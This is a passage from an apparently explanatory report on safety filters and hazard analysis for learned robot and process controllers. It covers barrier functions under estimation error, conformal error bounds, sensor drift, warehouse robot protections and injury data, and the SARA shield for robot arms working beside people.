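In a more recent physical test, Rober, Jia and How (2026) had a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, walk past two obstacles using only its own estimate of how far it had moved (*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*). In earlier trials this estimate had fallen short by up to 18 per cent, or 0.9 m over 5 m. The team also shifted the robot's estimated sideways position by 15 cm. The robot avoided the obstacles in seven of ten runs with an ordinary barrier-function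 filter, and in all ten with a filter that allowed for the error.

The result is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the better filter had a true collision rate of one in four, it would complete ten runs without a collision about 6 per cent of the time. The team had also set the error bound to cover both the growing drift and the shift they had introduced, but a robot at work might have an error that nobody has measured.

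This filter takes its margin from a neural network. The network first learned to imitate a worst-case calculation, then learned in simulation to reduce the margin where the robot didn't need it. The filter therefore has no formal guarantee. The worst-case version includes a check that can confirm that a particular command satisfies the barrier condition at the true state.

Rober and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulated flights of a small four-rotor aircraft with each of several filters. At the larger of two reported error settings, the ordinary filter was unsafe in 17.7 per cent of flights. The filter from *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, whose margin depends on numbers that the designer picks in advance, was unsafe in 15.5 per cent with a weak setting and 3.8 per cent with a strong one. The neural network and the worst-case calculation had no unsafe flights. The average flight took only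 slightly longer with the network (4.56 seconds) than with the ordinary filter (4.50 seconds). The aircraft only had to go around one obstacle, so the delay could be greater in a crowded space.

Another filter in the comparison searched for one command that was safe at every position the aircraft might be in. It also had no unsafe flights, but in 2 per cent of flights the aircraft did not reach its goal in time. If the aircraft might be slightly to the left or right of an obstacle's centre, steering either way could be wrong. This filter also took 45 milliseconds per command, compared with 0.6 for the network.

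### Where the error bound comes from

All these guarantees depend on e, so somebody has to work out how wrong the sensor can be. Conformal prediction can do this from recorded errors, without assuming they follow a particular distribution. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026) used it in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* for a simulated vehicle that had to pass between obstacles using noisy position measurements.

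They made 500 calibration runs in which they knew the vehicle's true state, and recorded the largest estimation error in each. For a 95 per cent guarantee, the bound is the 476th smallest of these errors (501 × 0.95, rounded up), which was 0.0742. The filter in effect enlarges every obstacle by slightly more than this, to cover the moments between measurements. If a new run resembles the calibration runs, the vehicle has at least a 95 per cent chance of avoiding the real obstacles throughout.

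The vehicle did better than 95 per cent in simulation, because other parts of the calculation were cautious. Still, the guarantee allows one failure in every 20 runs of five seconds each. A stricter guarantee, bounding the chance of failure at one in 10,000, would need at least 9,999 calibration runs, all with the true state known.

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the percentage is an average over possible sets of calibration data as well as over new runs. A team that happens to collect 500 unusually good runs will get a bound that is too small, and its vehicle can then fail more often than the guarantee suggests.

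For an ageing sensor, the requirement that new runs resemble the old ones is a bigger problem, because a sensor that drifts after calibration produces different errors from the ones in the records. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) lists sensor degradation among the conditions that invalidate the ordinary method. Regular recalibration can restore the guarantee for a while, but like a proof test, it needs a trustworthy reference.

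Yun and Azizan try to adjust the bound while the robot is running. Their method calculates an uncertainty score for each new measurement, for example from how much several neural networks disagree about it. It then multiplies this score by the largest ratio of true error to score in the calibration data to get the error bound. If that ratio is 2 m per unit and the score rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the bound grows from 0.2 to 0.8 m. They tested this only in simulation, on a small race car with a laser scanner and a four-legged robot with a camera.

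A bound that grows as the networks' predictions diverge should help when a camera captures a scene unlike anything in the training data. It would probably help less with slow sensor drift. A thermometer that reads two degrees low still gives an ordinary temperature, so the predictions would differ little.

### Controllers running on drifting sensors

A wrong reading does not always matter. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated 30 days in 20 building zones with drifting carbon dioxide sensors. A simple rule, not a learned controller, turned up the ventilation when a reading reached 1,000 parts per million. With ordinary drift, 2.6 per cent of its decisions differed from those it would have made with the true values, rising to 7 per cent with eight times the drift. Air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed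 in either case.

At the ordinary level of drift, the rule turned the ventilation up needlessly about as often as it failed to turn it up when needed, so the mistakes probably cancelled out. They would not cancel out for a controller that operates right at a limit with a sensor that drifts steadily in one direction.

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) address the earlier decision of whether to put a learned controller into service at all. They tested their method only in simulation, on a model of a papermaking line and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant with 52 measured variables. The papermaking stress tests varied sensor noise, sensor drift and delay.

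The method starts with a "deployment contract" that states which conditions the controller must handle and how often it may fail. A search program then looks for conditions close to the boundary between success and failure, and a neural network uses the results to estimate the controller's failure rate. Conformal prediction, based on 500 other controllers, adds a margin to that estimate. The method approves the controller if the estimate plus the margin is at most 5 per cent, and rejects it if the estimate alone exceeds 5 per cent. Otherwise, the method abstains and the plant uses a conventional controller.

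Of the controllers that the method approved, 4.4 per cent were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision on 88.6 per cent of controllers. It formally guarantees only that the chance of approving an unsafe controller is at most 10 per cent.

A controller counts as "unsafe" here if more than 5 per cent of its test runs fail. Each run's score combines the share of time outside the limits, the severity of the worst cases and the time taken to recover, so a run can pass with some violations. The test is useful for screening, but it does not show that a controller will always stay within its limits.

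The results also depend on how closely the contract matches real conditions. When the two differed by 10 per cent, the share of approved controllers that were unsafe rose to 7.2 per cent, and when they differed by 30 per cent, it rose to 19.4 per cent. Repeated recalibration reduced the 19.4 per cent to 9.2 per cent, still about twice the original share. An engineer who writes "drift of up to 1°C" into the contract therefore needs a way to tell when the drift has passed 1°C. Switching to the conventional controller may not help if it reads the same sensors.

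### Retraining on drifting data

Another option is to let the controller adapt to drift. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) describes a simulated test in which the measurements gradually became distorted while the machine stayed the same. A controller that updated its learned model corrected the resulting bias. Standard model predictive control had a persistent error, and a robust version stayed within its limits but could not correct the bias.

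In a real plant, nobody can be sure that the machine has stayed the same. Suppose a controller holds a reactor at 140 °C by adjusting the cooling, and the temperature sensor begins to read 0.1 °C lower each day. The controller reduces the cooling to keep the reading at 140 °C. After 20 days the reactor is at 142 °C, but the sensor still reads 140 °C. Saad Saoud notes that a control loop can mask a sensor fault in this way.

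A model trained before the drift can reveal the fault. Given the reduced cooling, it predicts 142 °C, two degrees above the reading. An alarm set to a difference of 1.5 °C would have gone off on day 15. But if the model retrains every day on the latest data, it learns that the reduced cooling goes with a reading of 140 °C. Its predictions stay within about 0.1 °C of the readings, so the alarm never sounds. After 100 days the reactor is at 150 °C. An interlock set at 150 °C would then act if it had its own accurate sensor, but not if it shared the drifting one.

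Retraining would have been right if the cause had been an ageing catalyst. A weaker catalyst produces less heat, so the reactor needs less cooling to stay at a true 140 °C. The old model would then be wrong, and its alarm would be false. The temperature readings and cooling flows can be identical in both cases, so training on them cannot distinguish the two. BCOOLER's daily retraining had the same limitation when it learned the 2°F offset between two thermometers.

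To tell them apart, engineers need a measurement from outside the loop, such as a reading from a second type of thermometer or a laboratory analysis of the product. They can also keep a frozen copy of the original model and compare it with the retrained one. If the two differ by more than a set amount, somebody should check the sensor before the next retraining.

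## Mobile robots in warehouses

Warehouse robots carry shelves, pallets and parcels, often within reach of people. Learned software may plan their routes and identify objects in their way, but engineers usually use a separate and much simpler device, a laser scanner, to trigger an emergency stop when anything comes too close.

### Protective fields

A laser scanner sweeps a beam around the robot and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers define a zone around the robot, called a protective field, and the robot stops if the scanner detects anything inside it. The field has to be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance, so it often changes with speed, as the open-source navigation project Nav2 explains in its documentation. Some robots also have an outer zone in which they only slow down.

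Suppose a robot takes 0.15 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². From 2 m/s, it travels 0.3 m before the brakes act and 2 m while braking, so its protective field must reach at least 2.3 m ahead. From 0.5 m/s, the field needs to reach only 0.2 m. Real fields also include allowances for measurement error and for people walking towards the robot. The robot needs both fields, because the long one would prevent it from pulling up to a workstation and the short one is too short to prevent collisions at full speed.

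The scanner's main advantage over a learned component is that it doesn't have to recognise a person. A camera system might mistake a crouching worker for a box, but the scanner stops for both. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* argues that a robot's safety system must behave predictably even when its AI perception fails. Nav2 offers a program that stops the robot using ordinary sensors, but warns that it gives less assurance than safety-rated hardware, whose maker has had to demonstrate its reliability.

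Protective fields have drawbacks. A scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor can miss a load that sticks out above that plane. The robot also stops for harmless events, such as someone crossing the far end of the field and walking away. In a busy warehouse these stops add up, so researchers and companies have looked for ways to avoid them.

### What DeepFleet decides

In 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and that a new AI model, DeepFleet, would coordinate its robots' movements and cut their travel time by 10 per cent. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes DeepFleet as a traffic management system for thousands of drive units such as Hercules and Pegasus, which carry goods around the warehouse.

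Amazon's researchers describe a more limited role for learned models. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* says that DeepFleet can already help assign tasks and route robots around congestion. The researchers planned to use the models at first to predict congestion, and called direct assignment of robots to tasks a longer-term goal. An earlier Amazon Science post, *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots*, similarly describes a learned forecast that would help a path planner that had treated each robot separately. On this evidence, the learned models mainly advise other software, though they may have been given more control since.

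*DeepFleet* (2025), by Amazon Robotics, describes four models trained on records of robot movements. The team tested how well each model predicted the next 60 seconds, using seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that it had kept out of the training. The best model overall predicted the share of travel time lost to congestion with a relative error of 3.4 per cent, so if the true share were 20 per cent, an error of that size would give a forecast of 19.3 or 20.7 per cent. But its predicted paths were on average 8.7 m away from the real ones, even after the team adjusted for differences in timing. The model can therefore forecast traffic, but it is not accurate enough to predict whether a robot will hit someone.

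This model predicts each robot's next action, such as moving forward, turning or waiting. A conventional program then goes through the robots one by one and tries to reserve the floor locations each move needs. If another robot has already reserved one of them, the robot waits instead. This works like a safety filter, since no prediction can put two simulated robots in the same place. However, the check applies only to the forecast, where the program has every robot's position and there are no people.

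In a system developed by researchers at MIT and the warehouse automation company Symbotic, a network trained by reinforcement learning decides which robots should go first, and a conventional planner works out their moves. According to MIT's *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*, each robot delivered about 25 per cent more packages in simulation than with other methods, but the system is still far from use in a real warehouse.

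Amazon says that systems such as its mobile robot Proteus use AI to understand the physical world while working alongside people. Its descriptions of DeepFleet do not cover what stops a robot when a person is in the way. If the robot has an independent stop that works, a bad traffic forecast from DeepFleet should only cause delays.

Routing can affect safety by changing how often a scanner has to stop a robot. Suppose a scanner fails once in every million such demands. If a new routing method sends twice as many robots through an aisle where people work, the scanners there will face about twice as many demands and fail about twice as often. An analyst who assessed only the scanner would miss this increase.

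### Steering around people instead of stopping

A barrier-function filter can slow a robot down or turn it slightly before it gets close enough to need an emergency stop. *Safe Human Robot Navigation in Warehouse Scenario* (Farrell, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a learned version on real robots. The researchers, from UC San Diego and the Japanese engineering company IHI, wanted robots to keep working around people without halting the whole fleet.

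The team drove each type of robot by remote control for about ten minutes and recorded two people walking for about 30 minutes. It used the driving data to train a model of how each robot responds to commands. It then combined the robots' paths with the pedestrians' paths and labelled as unsafe every moment when a robot was less than 0.7 m from a pedestrian.

The moments just before these were harder to label, because the robot might already have been unable to avoid the person. The program labelled such a moment safe only if some command would lead to a safe state similar to the training data. A neural network then learned a barrier function from the labels. The team trained separate functions for fixed obstacles, pedestrians and other robots.

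In use, the robot chooses from a short list of commands, which at the highest speed setting are the 35 combinations of five speeds and seven turning rates. Like BCOOLER, the program predicts the result of each command and discards any that look unsafe, here according to a barrier function. It then picks the remaining command that best moves the robot towards its goal. The open-source fleet software OpenRMF assigns tasks and sends each robot its destination.

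The first tests used one to three robots, with two fixed obstacles or one or two pedestrians, at three speed settings. The team repeated each setting ten times and reported no collisions. With a top speed of 1 m/s, the robots averaged 0.90 to 0.99 m/s. The team then had robots collect and deliver imaginary packages while people walked around:

| Robots and top speed | Pedestrians | Minimum distance | Path length | Average speed |
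|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four, 1.0 m/s | 0 | 0.76 m | 17.9 m | 0.66 m/s |
| Four, 1.0 m/s | 1 | 0.72 m | 18.7 m | 0.65 m/s |
| Four, 1.0 m/s | 2 | 0.71 m | 19.5 m | 0.63 m/s |
| Two, 1.5 m/s | 0 | 0.93 m | 15.7 m | 1.07 m/s |
| Two, 1.5 m/s | 1 | 0.83 m | 16.8 m | 1.07 m/s |
| Two, 1.5 m/s | 2 | 0.74 m | 18.6 m | 1.03 m/s |

With two pedestrians, the robots' paths were 9 and 19 per cent longer than with none, but their speed fell by only about 4 per cent. The speeds exclude time when the fleet software held the robots still.

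These are good results for a small amount of training data, but the team compared them only with runs without pedestrians. They did not give the same tasks to robots that simply stop when someone is close, so the study doesn't show how much time the barrier functions saved or whether they were safer.

The robots also had unusually good position data from a motion capture system, which tracks people and robots with fixed cameras. The smallest distance in the table is 1 cm above the limit, so a small position error could have hidden a violation. The distances also appear to be measured between the tracked positions of robot and person, not between their outer edges. If each extends 25 cm from its tracked position, a distance of 0.71 m leaves a gap of 21 cm.

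None of the 35 commands moves the robot backwards, so if a person keeps walking towards a stopped robot, the distance will fall below 0.7 m whatever the filter does. Meeting the limit therefore depends partly on people keeping their distance. A protective field requires the robot to stop before it reaches the person, which the robot can do by itself.

Farrell and colleagues trained the network by penalising it for breaking the barrier condition, but did not prove that it meets the condition in every state. They report that the robots kept the minimum distance in all their experiments, but write in their conclusion that the robots did so in "nearly all scenarios".

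### 3Laws' Supervisor

The software company 3Laws sells Supervisor, a barrier-function filter for robots. The company's chief executive, Andrew Singletary, helped test such a filter on a Segway in 2021. In *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI*, he argues that building in this kind of collision avoidance lets teams test new algorithms without risking equipment or people.

The company makes strong claims for Supervisor. In a notice about its integration with Nav2, Eventbrite's *Robotics Conferences and Presentations*, the company advertises "Provable Safety" and support for compliance with two safety standards. In another version, also on Eventbrite, it calls Supervisor a "drop-in replacement" for the traditional collision monitor.

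That monitor is Nav2's own stopping program, which has no safety rating either, so replacing it is very different from replacing a certified scanner. In a tutorial sponsored by 3Laws, the Nav2 developers recommend using Supervisor alongside safety-rated systems, not as a strict replacement for them.

Software can support compliance without being certified. According to Robotics Press' *3Laws Robotics*, 3Laws calls its software certifiable, not certified, and no customer has publicly obtained certification for a system with the software named in the safety case. Robotics Press is a minor source, but 3Laws does not appear to have announced a certificate by December 2026. "Provable" describes the mathematics of barrier functions, which assumes a correct model and correct measurements.

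The tutorial shows how a user's settings can undermine those assumptions. For cheap scanners that sometimes return incomplete data, it suggests accepting scans with the wrong number of readings and treating a missing reading as an infinite distance. If a dark jacket absorbs the laser beam, the filter may treat the person wearing it as empty space. This setting keeps the robot moving, but a safety-rated scanner should stop the robot when readings are unreliable.

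With simple path-following programs, the user must also switch off the program's collision detection, because it would stop the robot before Supervisor could steer it around an obstacle. This removes one layer of protection against collisions. The developers demonstrated Supervisor in videos, with a pallet blocking a route, robots meeting in an aisle and people walking in front of a robot, but did not count collisions or stops. They expected only a small improvement for robots that already have a good planner and replan their routes.

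The paid version can account for a certified scanner's protective fields and steer the robot to trigger them less often. This is probably the best use of such a filter in a warehouse, because if the filter is wrong, the scanner can still stop the robot, and the result is usually a delay.

### A hazard analysis from Amazon Robotics

In March 2026, Gianpiero Negri, who heads robotics safety at Amazon Robotics, presented an analysis of an AI-based warehouse robot at MIT's workshop on STAMP. STAMP is a way of studying accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) starts from an assumed baseline design, so the faults in that design are not necessarily faults of Amazon's robots in use.

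Negri first lists the losses to prevent. The most serious is a robot injuring or killing a worker, followed by damage to the building or equipment, then downtime. Three constraints follow from these:

- The robot must stay further from any person than its braking distance, at all times.
- It must drive at no more than 1 m/s within 2 m of a person, and no more than 0.5 m/s within 1 m.
- It must stay out of restricted zones, and must always be able to move in normal operation.

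The first constraint is well chosen, because a stopped robot has a braking distance of zero and satisfies it even if a person walks right up to it. The second requires the robot to brake early. A robot that brakes at 1 m/s² needs 1.5 m to slow from 2 m/s to 1 m/s, so it must start braking at least 3.5 m from the person. The third can conflict with the first. If a robot strays into a restricted zone and a worker blocks its way out, it must either stay in the zone or drive towards the worker.

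The baseline robot could only run normally or make an emergency stop, so it could not slow down gradually near people. It also could not detect when inputs differed from its training data or when its perception was getting worse. Its human operator received only periodic logs, and the robot did not confirm receipt of safety commands.

Negri describes how these gaps could lead to an injury. Workers might wear yellow vests that the perception software had not learned to recognise, and the software might misclassify them with high confidence. A change in the lighting might reduce its accuracy from 98.2 to 91.7 per cent over three months, more than quadrupling its error rate. Nothing breaks in either case, so a check for faulty parts would find no problem.

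Larger fleets can also cause timing problems. In one scenario, a site runs 50 robots on a system designed for 20, and the processing delay rises from 22 to 180 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 m/s then travels 36 cm during the delay instead of 4 cm. In another scenario, a passing robot blocks a scanner's view for 67 milliseconds, just as a person steps into the blind spot.

Negri proposes a supervisor that monitors the robot's sensors and learned software, predicts risks and slows the robot in steps. It would also resend any safety command that the robot did not acknowledge. These measures address the gaps in the baseline, but some of the requirements are much weaker than the constraints they are meant to enforce. For example, the first constraint applies at all times, but the perception software must detect only 98 per cent of hazards in 50,000 test scenarios, so it could miss 1,000 of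 them and still pass.

After detecting an unfamiliar input or drift, the supervisor has up to two seconds to slow the robot to 0.5 m/s. A robot that slowed evenly from 2 m/s over those two seconds would travel 2.5 m, further than the distance at which the speed limits begin. An independent protective field could cover both gaps because it doesn't depend on recognition or a warning. The baseline includes a simple proximity check, but Negri does not specify a separately certified scanner.

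The supervisor was still in development in March 2026, and the trials had no dates. The plan was to run ten robots for 30 days, then 120 for six months. Negri lists all eight safety requirements as satisfied, but at that stage this could only be a judgement about the design.

Even the larger trial would leave the rate of serious failures uncertain. If the 120 robots ran around the clock, they would complete about 525,000 robot-hours. If no serious failure occurred in that time, the calculation used for Yokkaichi would give an estimated upper limit of about one per 175,000 robot-hours. At that rate, a fleet of a million such robots would have nearly six serious failures an hour.

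### Injuries that a collision limit does not cover

The analysis counts an injury only if the robot causes it directly. A robot that brings shelves to a worker all day can satisfy all three constraints even if the worker strains a shoulder lifting items off the shelves.

Will Evans, a journalist at the investigative outlet Reveal, told Marketplace (2020) that Amazon expected workers to pick around 100 items an hour when they walked between shelves, and as many as 400 when robots brought the shelves to them. Picking with the robots also involves much less variety of movement.

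Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared injuries at Amazon fulfilment centres with and without robots. Their data covered more than 140 US warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to SuchScience's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Robotic centres had 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), severe injuries, such as broken bones, caused people to miss work, while non-severe injuries, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often led to lighter duties but no absence.

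A simple comparison of warehouses could mislead, because Amazon may have put robots in newer or busier buildings. The researchers therefore also used triple differences, a method that compares changes in injuries over time between groups, so that permanent differences between the buildings cancel out. The increase in non-severe injuries was especially sharp when the pace of work rose, such as during Prime Day and the winter holidays.

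The team also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic centres described the work as less exhausting but more repetitive, with targets two to three times higher in some cases. Ravindran and colleagues conclude that the faster pace explains at least part of the increase. This is plausible, though the study is observational and covers only one company.

Whether robots raise the total number of injuries depends on the proportion that are severe. If a conventional centre has 50 severe and 50 non-severe injuries a year, a similar robotic centre would have 30 severe and about 89 non-severe ones, based on the study's percentages, or about 19 more in total. The total would fall only if severe injuries made up more than about two thirds of those at the conventional centre.

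Reveal, however, found that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was 50 per cent higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its conventional ones, as Engadget reported. Another report, cited by OnLabor, put the 2019 rate at robotic sites at 7.9 per 100 workers, more than 54 per cent above the rate at non-robotic sites. Different definitions may partly explain why these figures seem to contradict the 40 per cent fall. "Serious" probably included injuries that led to lighter duties, which Ravindran and colleagues count as non-severe. Definitions alone would explain a 50 per cent increase only if about a quarter of serious injuries at conventional sites led to time off, so other differences between the warehouses may also have contributed.

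Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said that the time it gives injured workers to recover inflated the numbers, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020). Supply Chain Dive reports that Amazon had also attributed high injury rates to its diligence in reporting injuries. Both points could help explain why Amazon's rates are higher than other companies', but they could explain a difference between its own robotic and conventional sites only if the two kinds of site handle injuries differently.

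In a later reply, Amazon says that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time incidents than its other sites in 2022. The lower lost-time rate agrees with the study, but the lower recordable rate is harder to reconcile with a 77 per cent rise in minor injuries. Conditions may have changed after 2020, and Amazon's comparison may not adjust for differences between the sites.

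A company that tracked only injuries with lost workdays would see that these had fallen but miss the increase in other injuries. George Mason University recommends careful job design, rotation between tasks and realistic targets. A warehouse could also set a formal constraint on the pace of work, such as a maximum number of items per worker per hour. Software could enforce this easily, because it already controls how quickly robots bring shelves to each station. Choosing the maximum would be harder, because the faster pace is one of the main reasons for buying the robots.

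## A robot arm with a learned policy and a guaranteed stop

People who work beside a robot arm often share its table and reach across its path. Factories usually keep people away from a moving arm with a fence or a light curtain. Since 2022, Jakob Thumm, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich have developed SARA shield, a safety filter that lets a learned controller keep moving the arm while people work next to it. The filter checks each motion together with a way of stopping, and blocks any motion it cannot prove safe.

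### How far away a person has to be

The shield builds on an industrial rule called speed and separation monitoring. A moving robot must stay far enough from people to stop before anyone reaches it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives the required distance, the protective separation distance, as a sum of six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

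S_h is how far the person can travel before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is its braking distance. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes at a constant rate, stopping in another 0.4 seconds. The person travels 0.8 m in that half second, and the robot travels 0.1 m before it brakes and 0.2 m while braking. The gap between them must therefore be at least 1.1 m plus the three allowances.

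A learned vision system that finds people in camera images adds to the reaction time. If it adds 0.2 seconds, the person travels another 0.32 m and the robot another 0.2 m before braking begins. This adds 0.52 m to the distance, bringing it to 1.62 m, which would cover most of a workbench.

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, measured such delays by flashing a lamp and timing how long a camera system took to slow the robot. The delay was longest when the lamp flashed just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system had to finish processing that picture before starting on the next. A designer has to use this worst-case delay, not the average. The camera system still shortened a screwdriving task by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment, because it could set the robot's speed according to which body part was close. Bricher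 and Müller describe their work as a feasibility study, not a certified system.

Many robot cells apply the rule with a laser scanner's protective field and an outer slowing zone, as some mobile robots do. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which the robot's speed falls steadily from full to zero as a person crosses the outer zone. If the zone's boundaries were at 1.1 m and 2.1 m, the robot would run at half speed when a person was 1.6 m away. This method is simple, but it slows the robot just as much when the robot is moving away from the person.

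### Every motion comes with a stop

In the first version of the shield, which Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, tested in simulation, a controller trained by reinforcement learning chose new target angles for the arm's joints up to five times a second. The shield ran 250 times a second, so it made about 50 checks per decision. Slightly simplified, each check has five steps:

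1. The shield plans a smooth motion from the arm's current position to the controller's target.
2. It takes the next 4 milliseconds of that motion and adds a braking manoeuvre that brings the arm to rest along the same path.
3. It calculates everywhere that each part of the person's body could be until the arm is at rest, and the space that the arm would pass through.
4. If the two regions never overlap, the arm carries out the 4 milliseconds of motion, and the shield keeps the new braking manoeuvre in reserve.
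5. If they overlap, the arm carries out the braking manoeuvre from the last check that passed.

The third step is called reachability analysis. Suppose the system measures the position of a hand to within 2 cm, and the arm needs 0.1 seconds to stop. If the hand can move at no more than 2 m/s, it will be within 22 cm of its measured position when the arm stops, so the arm only has to keep out of that region. A slower arm stops sooner and can work closer to the hand. A fixed zone, by contrast, always has to allow for the arm's longest stopping time.

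The guarantee follows by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and it never begins a motion without a verified stop to follow it. If a check fails, the arm can still use the last stop it verified. A person can walk into the stopped arm, but the rule permits that contact.

The calculation has to be fast. Schepp, Thumm and colleagues report in *SaRA* that predicting the person's possible positions takes a few microseconds. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds a similar prediction into a barrier function that depends on the smallest distance expected during the stop.

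### Allowing harmless contact

An arm that has to stop before every possible contact stands still much of the time when someone is working beside it. Industrial standards therefore offer an alternative, power and force limiting, which permits contact below limits on force, pressure or energy. The shield's first version of power and force limiting, in the simulation package *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), slowed the arm to 5 mm/s before any possible contact. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) replaced this with energy limits that depend on the body part, the shape of the tool and whether the arm could clamp the person against something.

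The energy of a moving arm is ½mv², where m is the effective mass behind the contact. For one position of their test arm, the team calculated an effective mass of 4.26 kg. With that mass, some of their energy limits correspond to these speeds:

| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, blunt tool | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Hand free to move, edged tool | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Face, blunt tool | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
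| Hand clamped, edged tool | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

An energy limit T can also be converted into a peak force with F = √(2KT), where K is the stiffness of the body part. For a hand with a stiffness of 75,000 N/m, the limit of 0.49 J corresponds to about 270 N and the limit of 0.02 J to about 55 N.

The standards also include a simpler mode that caps the speed at 0.25 m/s. At that speed, this arm would carry 0.13 J, which is well below the limit for a hand and a blunt tool but more than six times the limit for a hand clamped by an edge. Thumm and colleagues argue that this cap doesn't guarantee safety for heavy robots or sharp tools.

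A free hand tolerates a much harder impact than a clamped one, so the arm can move faster if the shield can rule out clamping. The shield can do this if, for example, the gap between the arm and the table is wider than the body part, or the arm is moving away from the table. Otherwise, it applies the stricter limit. It also treats body parts that may be touching as one thicker part, in case the arm traps both hands together.

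These limits cover only the initial impact. If the arm keeps pressing on a trapped hand, something else has to detect the contact and respond. In the experiments, a force sensor on the arm did this within 0.1 seconds.

### Collisions and lost time in tests

Thumm and Althoff trained their simulated arm with and without the shield, using a recording of a person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. When the arm had to reach random positions, the unshielded controller hit the person in about 20 per cent of runs. The shielded controller never hit the person while the arm was moving. Both reached the target in about 65 per cent of runs. In about 10 per cent of the shielded runs, the person walked into the stopped arm. The remaining shielded runs ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the target.

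In a second task, the person stood between the start and the target. The unshielded controller collided in almost every run during the first half of training and never learned to reach the target. The shielded controller learned to move around the person. Each collision ended a run, so the shield probably helped by letting runs last long enough for the controller to find a way round.

The team also counted how often the shield intervened, a figure that the companies behind the distillation column and the chiller plants did not publish. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) describes a later simulation in which the shield acted in 2.5 per cent of the controller's steps after training, or about ten times in a full run of 400 steps. In a simpler test environment, a small penalty for interventions during training had no effect,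 and a larger one made the controller avoid interventions at the expense of its task.

A better method checked each decision in advance and replaced any that might trigger a stop. This reduced interventions to about 0.25 per cent of steps, or one per run. The team also ran the trained controllers on a real arm, which moved more smoothly with this method. They showed these runs only in a video and gave no counts.

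To measure lost time, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and assembling parts, for three minutes each. They then simulated an arm moving back and forth across the same workspace and measured how much of its motion it completed under different safety rules, compared with an arm that had none:

| Safety rule (blunt tool) | Motion completed |
|---|---|
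| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Check every motion, no contact with a moving arm | 59.2% |
| Permit contact, always assume clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield, with clamping ruled out where possible | 92.6% |

In tests, a real arm spent 93.7 per cent of its time in useful motion with the full shield, or about 56 minutes in an hour. With the version that stops before any contact, it spent 55.9 per cent, or about 34 minutes. The arm followed a fixed pick-and-place motion rather than a learned one, so the tests measure only how much useful motion the safety rule takes away.

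The researchers also made the arm hit measuring devices on purpose. They ran 100 clamping impacts, five for each combination of four tool shapes and five simulated body parts, and none exceeded its force limit. The arm also struck a pendulum 145 times, and the energy it transferred always stayed below the set limit. For the clamping tests, the researchers entered the body part's position manually, so the tests support the energy calculation but don't show that the system would have found a real hand.

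### Arms that follow cameras and written instructions

Newer robot arms often use a vision-language-action model, a learned controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into motions. The model can attempt tasks it was not specifically trained for, which makes its motions hard to predict. Many of these models, and related ones called diffusion policies, learn from human demonstrations and produce a short sequence of moves at a time.

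The original shield accepted a single target and planned to stop there, so given a sequence of targets, it would have had to stop at each one or skip some. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) added a planner that fits one smooth path through the next few moves. They tested it on a real arm that sorted blocks while a person took some away, took blocks from a person's hand, and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. A diffusion policy did all three tasks. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, did only the handover because it performed poorly on the others.

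Over 30 runs of each combination, the average success rate was 79 per cent without the shield and 80 per cent with it. Without the shield, the arm broke the safety condition in every run and for 56 per cent of the time. The arm breaks this condition as soon as a contact with too much energy becomes possible, even if it hits no one. With the shield, it never broke the condition, which is expected if the software works, because the shield enforces the same condition that the team used to count violations.

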